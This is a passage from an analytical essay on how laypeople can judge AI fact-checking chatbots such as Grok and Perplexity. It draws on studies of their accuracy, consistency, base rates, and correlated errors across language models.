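But using a verifier often isn't enough to learn its track record. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, some participants got advice from a model that was always right and others from one that was always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate models 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate models persuaded participants 48% of the time and the accurate ones 38%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.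 Real verifiers differ far less in accuracy than these models did, so a user who wants to compare two of them will need to look up the correct answers and record how often each verifier is right.

### A test a layperson could run

The reader could compare A and B over a few months as follows:

1. Choose one kind of claim, such as local politics, and keep a separate record for any other kind.
2. Log every post of that kind that raises a doubt, including the dull ones. Do this before the answer is widely known, because afterwards a chatbot may only be repeating it.
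3. Give each post to both chatbots in the same words. Start a new conversation each time, since earlier messages can affect the answer. Save the verdict, the date and the model's version.
4. Write down straight away what would settle the claim, such as council minutes or an election result. Another chatbot's opinion doesn't count.
5. Score each verdict once the claim is settled, and count false alarms, misses and refusals to answer separately.

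Suppose she ends up with 40 settled claims, of which 20 were true and 20 false, and that neither chatbot refused to answer. The results might look like this:

| | False alarms (20 true claims) | Misses (20 false claims) | Correct verdicts (40 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 2 | 3 | 35 |
| Chatbot B | 8 | 1 | 31 |

She can tell which chatbot is better only from the claims on which they disagreed. Suppose there were ten of these and A was right about seven. A coin tossed ten times lands heads at least seven times in about 17% of trials, so A could easily have done this well by luck if the two were equally good. The false alarms are more informative, because B called eight true claims false and A called only two false. That gives her some reason to discount B when it says "false" and A says "true".

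### What forty claims leave open

A was right on 87.5% of the 40 claims, but in a sample that small, a verifier with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 74% to 95% could plausibly have got the same score.

A simulation by Huang, in *Track Records*, shows the danger of judging early. Simulated scientists try to work out how biased a coin is by tossing it, and each can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. At first, some have good records through luck alone. When the others adopt the opinions of these early leaders, the group becomes less accurate than one whose members ignore each other. Accuracy improves greatly when they wait for 50 predictions before consulting anyone. That number is specific to Huang's model and isn't a rule for testing chatbots, but someone who adopts a chatbot because its first three answers were right is making the same mistake.

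The claims in the test may also differ from the ones she most needs help with. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, that shows he is good at fitting them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. For the same reason, Amina's notes on council business were little help with a war photograph. The asthma question is harder still, because the reader may never see an outcome that settles it.

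With most sources, it is reasonable to trust a little beyond what one can check because, as Magnus says, it would be a coincidence if a source's reliability ended exactly where one's own knowledge does. He found that this reasoning can fail with chatbots. In 2023, ChatGPT could describe a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science fairly well and then be flatly wrong about a related thesis that only a handful of papers mention. Models have improved enormously since then, but the same problem may still arise with other subjects on which little has been written, such as a town's weedkiller.

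Finally, the record goes out of date. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because companies adjust them even between major updates. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the company may have corrected only that answer. The reader could start a new count whenever the version changes, but then she would rarely have enough cases. If she keeps the old cases, some of her evidence is about a model she no longer uses.

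### Signs of trustworthiness that anyone can fake

Porter (2024) argues in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* that people deciding whom to trust look for ability, goodwill and integrity, and that manipulators can fake all three. Porter argues that this can deceive reasonably careful people, including those who check what they hear.

In 2015, the American broadcaster Alex Jones claimed that the US government had used "gay bombs" on its own troops, and he told new listeners to search for "pentagon tested gay bomb". Anyone who did would have found BBC and Guardian reports that the Pentagon had once tried to develop such a weapon. The reports made him look well informed, even though they didn't support his claim that the government had used one.

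Porter's other main example is a forum run by the Flat Earth Society. Visitors learn a calculation that supposedly shows nobody could photograph Chicago from the Michigan shore if the earth were round, and then they see such a photograph. They can confirm the arithmetic and the photograph themselves and still miss the false assumption behind the calculation.

In both cases the audience did some checking, but someone else had chosen what they would check. A chatbot's answer can mislead in the same way, without anyone intending it, if its links lead to real pages that support a slightly different claim. Goodwill is also easy to fake. Porter describes manipulators who flatter their followers by calling them more intelligent than other people, and flattery also worked for the language models in Jones and colleagues' study. Credentials can mislead too, for instance if a company advertises a high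 score on a test whose questions were in the model's training data. Porter argues from cases like these rather than experiments, and so can explain how the deception works but not how often it succeeds.

The layperson's test is harder to fake because the user chooses claims whose outcomes nobody knows yet, such as the result of next month's council vote. A company can't train a model on those outcomes, as it can on famous fact-checks.

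### Does the method already require expertise?

Levy's main objection is that novices can't use Goldman's criteria well when they most need them. Goldman wanted the criteria to distinguish novices who trust well from those who trust badly. Levy agrees that people use the criteria and that they are reasonable to consider. But in a lasting dispute, applying each one requires answering a question that takes expertise, such as whether a funding source has corrupted a field or whether a past success is relevant to the present question.

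He compares this to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field judges a question in another. Philosophers generally regard such judgments as unreliable. A novice who uses the criteria to choose between experts is also judging matters outside her competence, with less training than the trespassing expert.

Levy concludes that the criteria extend trust from one source to another but can't create it. Someone who trusts mainstream universities will trust the people they certify. A climate contrarian may respect credentials just as much, but from different institutions. Levy thinks the contrarian usually goes wrong by trusting the wrong sources from the start, not by failing to check credentials or funding, so more of those checks won't correct the mistake.

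This objection applies to the layperson's test. Suppose two people run it on the same 40 claims. One checks them against official records, while the other thinks the records are fabricated and uses a partisan website. They could prefer different chatbots even though both followed every step.

I think Levy is right about claims that people can settle only by trusting an institution, but less convincing about claims whose outcome anyone can see. If a post says that a library will close for good on Monday, both testers can try the door on Tuesday. Levy accepts that track records are useful in simple cases, but says that disputes with such clear answers tend not to last, because people have usually used the evidence already. That may be true of arguments about climate change, which have gone on for decades, but it is much less true of chatbots, which change every few months and whose answers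 most users have never scored.

Goldman's method therefore still partly works, and it works best for ruling verifiers out. If a verifier invents a source or refuses to acknowledge an established fact that embarrasses its owner, the user has good reason to distrust it and needs little expertise to notice. Eloquent arguments are almost no reason to trust a verifier. A good record is a better reason, but only for the verifier's current version and for claims like those the user has scored.

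The reader still can't tell from this whether the weedkiller causes asthma. For questions like that, Grundmann would have her rely on science as an institution, presuming that working scientists are competent, following them where they broadly agree, and withdrawing her trust if she learns of fraud or the suppression of dissent. Levy would say that this only extends a trust she already has. He hopes for new institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognize, as trade associations once did for honest sellers. Until such institutions exist for chatbots, she would do better to look up what public health agencies have concluded about the weedkiller than to choose between A and B.

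## How accurate are AI verifiers today?

Most people will have to rely on tests of AI verifiers that someone else has run. These tests differ in which models they cover, how the claims were chosen, and what counted as a right answer, so averaging their scores, which range from excellent to dismal, would make no sense.

### Grok and Perplexity against professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues conducted the largest study of AI verification in everyday use, gathering the English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They have revised the paper several times since February 2026. Wack and Warren report figures from the newest version, *Fact-checking using AI*, which dates from September.

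Most requests concerned politics, economics and current events. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. That alone doesn't show the bots are biased, because earlier studies found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and ordinary people.

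The researchers measured the bots' accuracy by comparing them with human fact-checkers. In the newest version, three hired professionals rated 188 posts. Verdicts from Grok-3, a model xAI released in early 2025, matched a fact-checker's rating 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With only 188 posts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

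The February version was less favorable to the bots. On 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves. However, Renault and colleagues also tested Grok through its API, which lets software send questions directly to a model. The API versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their agreement rates were not significantly different from the rate among the fact-checkers. The bot on X has to work out what a user is asking from a short reply in a thread, which might explain some of the difference. A model's score in a laboratory test may therefore overstate the accuracy someone gets by tagging @grok.

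The two bots often disagreed with each other too. They agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post "true" and the other "false", and on the remaining third or so, they differed less sharply.

Wack and Warren found much more agreement in early 2026. They sampled 600 of Grok's verdicts, with equal numbers of "true", "false" and "mixed", and had a Perplexity model with web search judge the same posts. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Much of the increase probably comes from leaving the "mixed" verdicts out of these figures, though both systems may also have improved since 2025. Perplexity judged the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 "mixed" cases it could resolve. None of these results directly measure accuracy, because two bots that read the same web pages can make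 the same mistake.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they were told it came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity.

### When the fact-checkers disagree

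When two fact-checkers give the same post different ratings, even a perfect verifier would have to disagree with at least one of them. Grok's agreement rate of 57.9% therefore doesn't necessarily mean it is wrong four times in ten.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there are three possible ratings ("true", "false" and "mixed") and each fact-checker picks the right one with probability *p*. Suppose also that they make mistakes independently and are equally likely to pick either wrong rating. Two fact-checkers then agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake, which happens with probability

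*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/2.

For this to equal 59.3%, *p* must be about 75%, so even a perfect verifier would agree with a fact-checker only about 75% of the time. A verifier with Grok's 57.9% agreement would be right about 73% of the time.

These numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates of anyone's real accuracy. Fact-checkers consult many of the same sources, so they probably share some mistakes. When they do, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Some claims also have no single right rating. If the city's libraries have closed only for repairs, one fact-checker might choose "mixed" and another "false" without either getting the facts wrong.

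Similar agreement rates can also come from different kinds of error. The fact-checkers might disagree mainly about borderline posts, while Grok gets some easy ones wrong. It would be more useful to know how often Grok's rating differs from the fact-checkers' when all three agree, and how often it rates a post true when they rate it false.

Community Notes offer another comparison, though a weak one, because the vast majority of posts had no displayed note. Wack and Warren found displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true, so the notes and Grok tend to agree.

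### Claims with a settled answer

Another approach is to test models on claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated. The Stanford test described earlier used PolitiFact ratings from an 18-year period. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that the models needed curated evidence to rate claims reliably, even when they could search the web and reason at length before answering.

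The task was harder than what most users ask of a model. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A model that picks "False" when PolitiFact picked "Pants on Fire" has missed the label, but the user still learns what she needed to know. The task was easier in another way, because PolitiFact had already investigated every claim and published its findings.

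NewsGuard (2025), which rates the reliability of news sources, reported in September that ten leading chatbots spread false claims about controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Euronews (2025), the testers presented ten false claims to the chatbots as neutral questions, as leading questions that assumed the claim was true, and as malicious prompts written to get around the chatbots' safeguards. The figures need careful reading because people who sincerely want to know whether a post is true mostly ask neutral questions. Also, since every claim was false, the test could measure misses but not false alarms.

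More recent results are better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda in an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the charity's new benchmark of AI chatbots, is also fairly encouraging about settled facts. Full Fact staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, then assessed by hand the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions.

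The mistakes Full Fact did find were often about time and place. Some chatbots presented old information as current or missed policy changes. Others presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The German broadcaster DW saw similar errors in 2025, when it joined 21 other media organizations in testing AI assistants on news questions. It found problems with accuracy in 29% of the answers to its own questions. One assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

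If a verdict depends on a rule or an officeholder, a reader can check for this kind of error by asking the chatbot what date its information comes from and which region it covers, then verifying both details herself.

### Breaking news and war footage

Verifiers do much worse when an event is only hours old, especially if the question is about a picture. There may be no reliable report yet for the system to find.

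On March 9, 2026, a caption on X falsely claimed that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed firefighters in Tel Aviv. According to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), Grok missed the error and told users that the video did show Tel Aviv. It also raised a false alarm, saying that a real photograph of the same fire was AI-made.

That fire came during the war that followed the US and Israeli attack on Iran on February 28. The fighting spread across the region before a ceasefire on April 8. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes far more manipulated content, with far greater reach, than in earlier conflicts. According to Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, when X users asked Grok about images from the Iranian city of Minab connected with a deadly strike on a school there, it wrongly placed them in Jakarta, then gave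 other users a different explanation. Grok also identified an AI-made video of missiles hitting a city as real footage.

False alarms can do particular harm in a war, because they give people a reason to dismiss real suffering. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that in July 2025 Grok misidentified a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014. An Associated Press photographer had taken it in Gaza that month. Users repeated Grok's answer and called for the authentic picture to be flagged as misinformation. In August, Grok misidentified an Agence France-Presse photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza as an old picture from Yemen.

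Other chatbots besides Grok have this problem. In August 2026, Full Fact reported that several chatbots had made errors about war footage, AI-made images of banners and a fake council poster.

These cases show that such errors happen and can be serious, but they don't provide an error rate, because journalists notice a chatbot's mistakes more readily than its correct answers, and fact-checkers test it on claims they already consider worth investigating. Indicator strongly advises against trusting Grok for a one-off check of conflict imagery or fast-moving news, but points to research suggesting that its assessments may be right more often than wrong over many checks. Both can be true because most requests concern plain factual claims, so a verifier could do well overall and still be unreliable on war photographs.

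### Right once and right every time

In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a bombed-out airport drew almost 7 million views on X, and hundreds of users asked Grok whether it was real. NPR (2025) found that the answers varied "sometimes minute to minute", from "likely shows real damage" to "likely not authentic". Euronews (2025) reports that Grok also gave different locations, placing the damage in Tel Aviv after a Houthi missile strike in one answer and in Tehran after an Israeli strike in another. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), which draws on about 130,000 posts, documents other incorrect and conflicting verdicts.

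A user usually sees only one of these answers, so she doesn't know that someone who asked a minute earlier got a different one. Tests that ask each question only once also miss these differences. Full Fact therefore put its questions to the chatbots daily, and found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer. Britain's Open Data Institute found extremely high variance in models' answers to questions about public services.

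*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency more precisely. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four, and each group tests the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The researchers asked each of 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic every question six times.

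They then calculated how likely a model is to be right every time. If it answers a question correctly on five of six attempts, its single-try accuracy is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the chance that four attempts are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score requires four correct attempts on each of the four questions in a group, or 16 in total.

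| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single attempt, but by 29 points when every answer has to be right.

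GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely drops between the first and second columns. When it gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong again, so someone who checks an answer by asking a second time would see the same mistake and might well feel reassured. Asking again is a better check with a weaker model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which makes many of its mistakes only some of the time. Consistent answers are therefore only weak evidence that a verifier is right, although contradictory answers are a good reason to distrust it.

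Changing the question may reveal more than repeating it. When one of the 12 best models gave any wrong answers within a group of four questions, they were usually all to the same question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Similarly, a verifier might debunk the library rumor about one city and accept it about another. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that the researchers had changed, and either answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. This is worrying in a fact-checker because old hoaxes often return with a new name or date.

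The benchmark results also suggest that AI verifiers struggle with war photographs partly because they misread images, not only because news reports are scarce. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions and by only 3 on visual ones.

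The models also did not reliably indicate uncertainty. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures the researchers examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

These results don't measure how often AI fact-checkers make mistakes, because the models had no search tools, Grok wasn't tested, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong.

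### Detectors of AI-made text and images

A detector gives each item a score, and whoever runs it sets the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more AI-made items but also flags more genuine ones. A company that advertises "99% accuracy" hasn't told a student how often its detector flags work that people wrote themselves, which is what she most needs to know.

That rate can differ greatly between groups. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, but they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. Many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a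 second language tend to use a smaller, more predictable vocabulary.

Newer detectors can be much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on almost 2,000 human-written passages and on AI-written text. The best, Pangram, had false alarm and miss rates close to zero, while the open-source detector did far worse. Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide what rate of false alarms it can accept, then compare how much AI text each detector catches. A university would need to check the false alarm rate separately for its second-language students, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high.

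An image detector's score on an old test set can be badly misleading. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues collected fake and genuine media that had circulated online in 2024 and measured how well open-source detectors ranked the fakes above the genuine items. Scores were 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Image generators have changed a great deal since 2024, so even these results may not hold for recent images.

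Signed provenance data doesn't involve such guesswork, and it could have helped with the Glasgow video. If the camera had signed a record of when and where it was filming, anyone could have seen that the Tel Aviv caption was false. But platforms have to keep the record when the video is uploaded. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* posted an AI-made video with provenance data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real.

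The signing device can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make the company's Z6III camera sign an image that it hadn't taken.

### Where the record is strong, weak or missing

AI verifiers have the strongest record on settled facts that reliable sources have covered at length. Based on the 2026 tests, a reader can reasonably expect a leading chatbot to be right about a well-known political rumor. She has less reason to expect a correct answer if that answer has changed recently or depends on where she lives.

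AI verifiers have a weak record on breaking news and on the origin of photographs and video. The evidence is largely individual failures, but there are many, and they continued through 2026. In September, Grok was still identifying the altered photograph of the White House dinner as authentic.

There is hardly any data on how accurately AI verifiers answer some common questions. Professional fact-checkers rarely check local claims such as the library post, so these claims seldom appear in test sets. The largest study of Grok and Perplexity covers only English requests, although more than half of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample were in other languages. Most published figures for chatbots either combine false alarms with misses or measure only one of them.

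Many of the best-known findings also describe models that companies have since replaced, including the comparison of Grok-3 with fact-checkers, NewsGuard's 35%, DW's results and the contradictory verdicts on the airport video. Wack and Warren's data come from early 2026, so the models they cover are also several versions old. Full Fact's benchmark and *Humanity's First Exam* are much more current, but neither tests what most users of X do, which is to tag Grok under a post someone else wrote a few hours ago.

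## How much should one verdict, or several that agree, change your mind?

How likely a verdict is to be right depends on both the verifier's error rates and what share of the claims it checks are false. Suppose a verifier flags 90% of false claims as false, but also flags 10% of true ones. If half of the claims it checks are false, a claim it flags is 90% likely to be false. If only 5% are false, a claim it flags is about 32% likely to be false.

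### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If half of the submitted claims are false, the odds that a given claim is false are 1 to 1. If 5% are false, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the verdict is if the claim is false than if it is true. For a flag from X, it is 0.90/0.10, or 9. The flag therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 9. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, a probability of 9/28, or about 32%.

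Counting claims gives the same result. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false, and X flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 true claims, so only 45 of its 140 flags are correct. The absence of a flag is more reliable here, since just 5 of the 860 unflagged claims are false.

The base rate, the share of submitted claims that are false, can differ greatly between two uses of the same software. A reader who asks about the library post already has some reason to doubt it, and posts that people doubt are probably false more often than posts in general. Grok judged about half of the questioned posts to be true, so a base rate near 50% is a reasonable guess for a verifier that people consult. A verifier that scans a whole feed mostly checks posts nobody had reason to doubt. If 5% of them are false, about two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms. To make 90% of its flags correct while still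 catching 90% of the false claims, its developers would have to cut its false alarms from one true claim in 10 to about one in 190.

These figures assume that X makes errors at the same rate in both settings, but it may not, because the claims people doubt could also be harder to check. The base rate is only a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the claim. A reader who saw the library open this morning should already think the post is very likely false, whatever share of other posts are false.

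Each verdict a verifier can give has its own likelihood ratio. In the layperson's test described earlier, chatbot A called 17 of 20 false claims false, but also 2 of 20 true claims, a ratio of 8.5. Chatbot B called 19 of the false claims false, but also 8 of the true ones, a ratio of about 2.4. At a 50% base rate, a claim that A calls false is 89% likely to be false, compared with 70% for B. B's "true" verdicts are more reliable than A's, because B called only one false claim true and A called three true.

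### Adding another verifier

Suppose the reader now asks verifier Y, which has the same error rates as X, and Y also flags the post. How much more confident this should make her depends on how Y's verdicts are related to X's.

Goldman worked out the relevant formula when he asked whether a novice should side with the larger group of experts. Let H be the hypothesis that the claim is false, and let X and Y stand for a flag from each verifier. The likelihood ratio for both flags together is

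P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H),

where the bar means "given". The probability that both flag a claim is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X has. The ratio therefore equals

P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H) / [P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X, not-H)].

The two terms for X alone give 9, as before. The other two terms add Y's contribution by comparing how often Y also flags a claim that X flagged when the claim is false with how often it does when the claim is true. The table shows three cases at a 5% base rate.

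| Relation of Y to X | Y repeats the flag if the claim is false | Y repeats the flag if the claim is true | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 90% | 10% | 81 | 81% |
| Partly dependent | 95% | 60% | 14.25 | 43% |
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 9 | 32% |

Two verifiers are conditionally independent if, once you know whether a claim is true, knowing one's verdict doesn't help you predict the other's. In that case, Y's flag multiplies the odds that the claim is false by another 9. If Y is a copy, it repeats every flag whether or not the claim is false, so its flag adds no evidence and the probability stays at 32%.

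In the partly dependent case, Y's contribution is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. X flagged 45 false claims and 95 true ones in the batch of 1,000, and Y repeats about 43 of the correct flags and 57 of the false alarms. Testing each verifier separately wouldn't reveal this dependence, because Y can still flag exactly 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones overall.

Disagreement would be much more informative here. If Y did not flag a claim that X had flagged, the probability that the claim is false would fall from 32% to under 6%, because Y rarely disagrees with X when X is right.

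Two accurate verifiers can be conditionally independent and still agree often, because both tend to give the correct answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they also tend to agree when one of them is wrong.

### The guru and his followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from the follower. Similarly, hearing a rumor from four people who all accepted it uncritically adds nothing to hearing it from one of them.

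The follower's terms in the formula still cancel if he repeats only 80% of the guru's opinions, or 40%, as long as he is just as likely to repeat a false one as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second opinion can add to the first. The second person may reach it by a separate route, as when two eyewitnesses each saw the event, or may examine the first person's reasons critically, and so might have rejected a mistaken conclusion. In the library case, a verifier that finds the council's notice on its own follows a separate route from one that relies on a news report. A verifier that reads another's answer and checks the cited notice is examining that answer critically, provided that it would sometimes change the verdict.

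A majority can therefore deserve less weight than a minority. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't be inclined to think a novice should side with the creationists, because he assumes they depend more on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do.

### Coady's objection

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, calls Goldman's assumption the non-independence principle and argues that it isn't true in general. (He is not the C. A. J. Coady who defended default trust.) Suppose that several sensible people repeat a meteorologist's forecast because they know her record. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves. Their choice to follow her is then evidence that she is reliable, even if they would have repeated this forecast whether it was right or wrong.

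According to Alves and Posselt in *DESACORDO E DEFERÊNCIA A ESPECIALISTAS*, Coady objects that Goldman treats the probabilities in the mathematics as fixed. These probabilities are supposed to measure what it is rational to believe on the evidence, so they can change when the novice learns who trusts the source.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists accepted human-caused warming because a few colleagues had established it, they are well placed to judge which colleagues to believe. Coady similarly argues that a rumor usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people pass on what they find plausible. Alexandra rejects this argument because a group with false beliefs will find the wrong things plausible, as happened with the blood libel, a false accusation against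 Jews that spread through medieval Europe.

Coady is right about the forecast, but Goldman's formula can accommodate it. Suppose the reader thinks X is equally likely to be the good verifier described above or a worthless one that flags half of all claims at random. A flag from X now has a likelihood ratio of only 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. At a 5% base rate, it raises the probability that the claim is false to 11%.

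Now suppose a friend repeats the flag. He hasn't looked into the claim, but he has tested X thoroughly and would repeat its verdicts only if it had passed. The reader learns from his agreement that X is the good verifier, which raises the probability to 32%. Given what she knew beforehand, he was more likely to repeat a correct flag than a false alarm, because a correct flag was more likely to have come from a good verifier. So he wasn't a non-discriminating reflector for her, although he would have been for someone who already knew that X had passed.

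In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett illustrates this distinction with a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. An onlooker who doesn't know how Chad assessed Beth learns something when he copies her, but one who already knows that Chad thinks highly of her learns nothing more. The second onlooker would have had just as much reason to trust Beth if Chad had been ill on the day of the exam.

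The friend's agreement can't take the reader past 32%, the figure she would have reached if she had known from the start that X was good, and neither could the agreement of a hundred more friends who had tested X. Coady's point helps an AI verifier that repeats a fact-checker's rating only if the verifier is good at choosing sources, and chatbots have repeated misinformation even after Full Fact had published corrections, Full Fact found.

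### How often models make the same mistakes

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we should presume that one expert's opinion doesn't affect the probability of another's. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. The evidence on language models supports presuming independence even less.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

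Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Some of the shared errors were probably the fault of the test, because a few questions depended on documents the models hadn't received and one had a self-contradictory answer option.

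When a verdict can only be true or false, two verifiers that are both wrong must give the same answer, so how much their agreement should count depends on how often they are wrong together. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. They tested 15 models that developers have released for others to run, some far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

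Gorbett and colleagues also give a formula for how often two models share an error. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

They apply it to false claims that both models accept, but it works equally well for false alarms. If X and Y each raise false alarms on 10% of true claims and their errors are independent, both will do so on 1% of true claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 3.7%.

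Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 on a different task. If those correlations held for both the misses and the false alarms of X and Y, a claim flagged by both would have a 50% to 57% chance of being false at the 5% base rate. That is higher than the 32% from a single flag but well below the 81% from two flags with independent errors.

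Kohli's task resembles checking a claim against a passage. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% if their errors had been independent.

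Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *φ*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 have about 2.2 effective votes, and even an unlimited number would have only about 2.6. The panel did no better than its best member in this test and did worse in two others.

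Human agreement isn't a perfect standard for such ambiguous sentences, so some of what Kohli counts as shared error may be a shared but defensible reading. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a similar gap in a study of school math tutoring, where three models labeling students' mistakes agreed with one another more closely than any of them agreed with human experts. Whether or not the models were wrong, someone who saw only their agreement would have overestimated how well they matched human judgment.

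### Why their errors overlap

Models can make the same mistakes because their training data includes much of the same public text. If a falsehood is common in that text, or a recent event is missing from it, several models may get the same question wrong. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian test depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data.

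One model can also be built from another, and a user may have no way to find out. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between models from Google and the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In their data, models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors.

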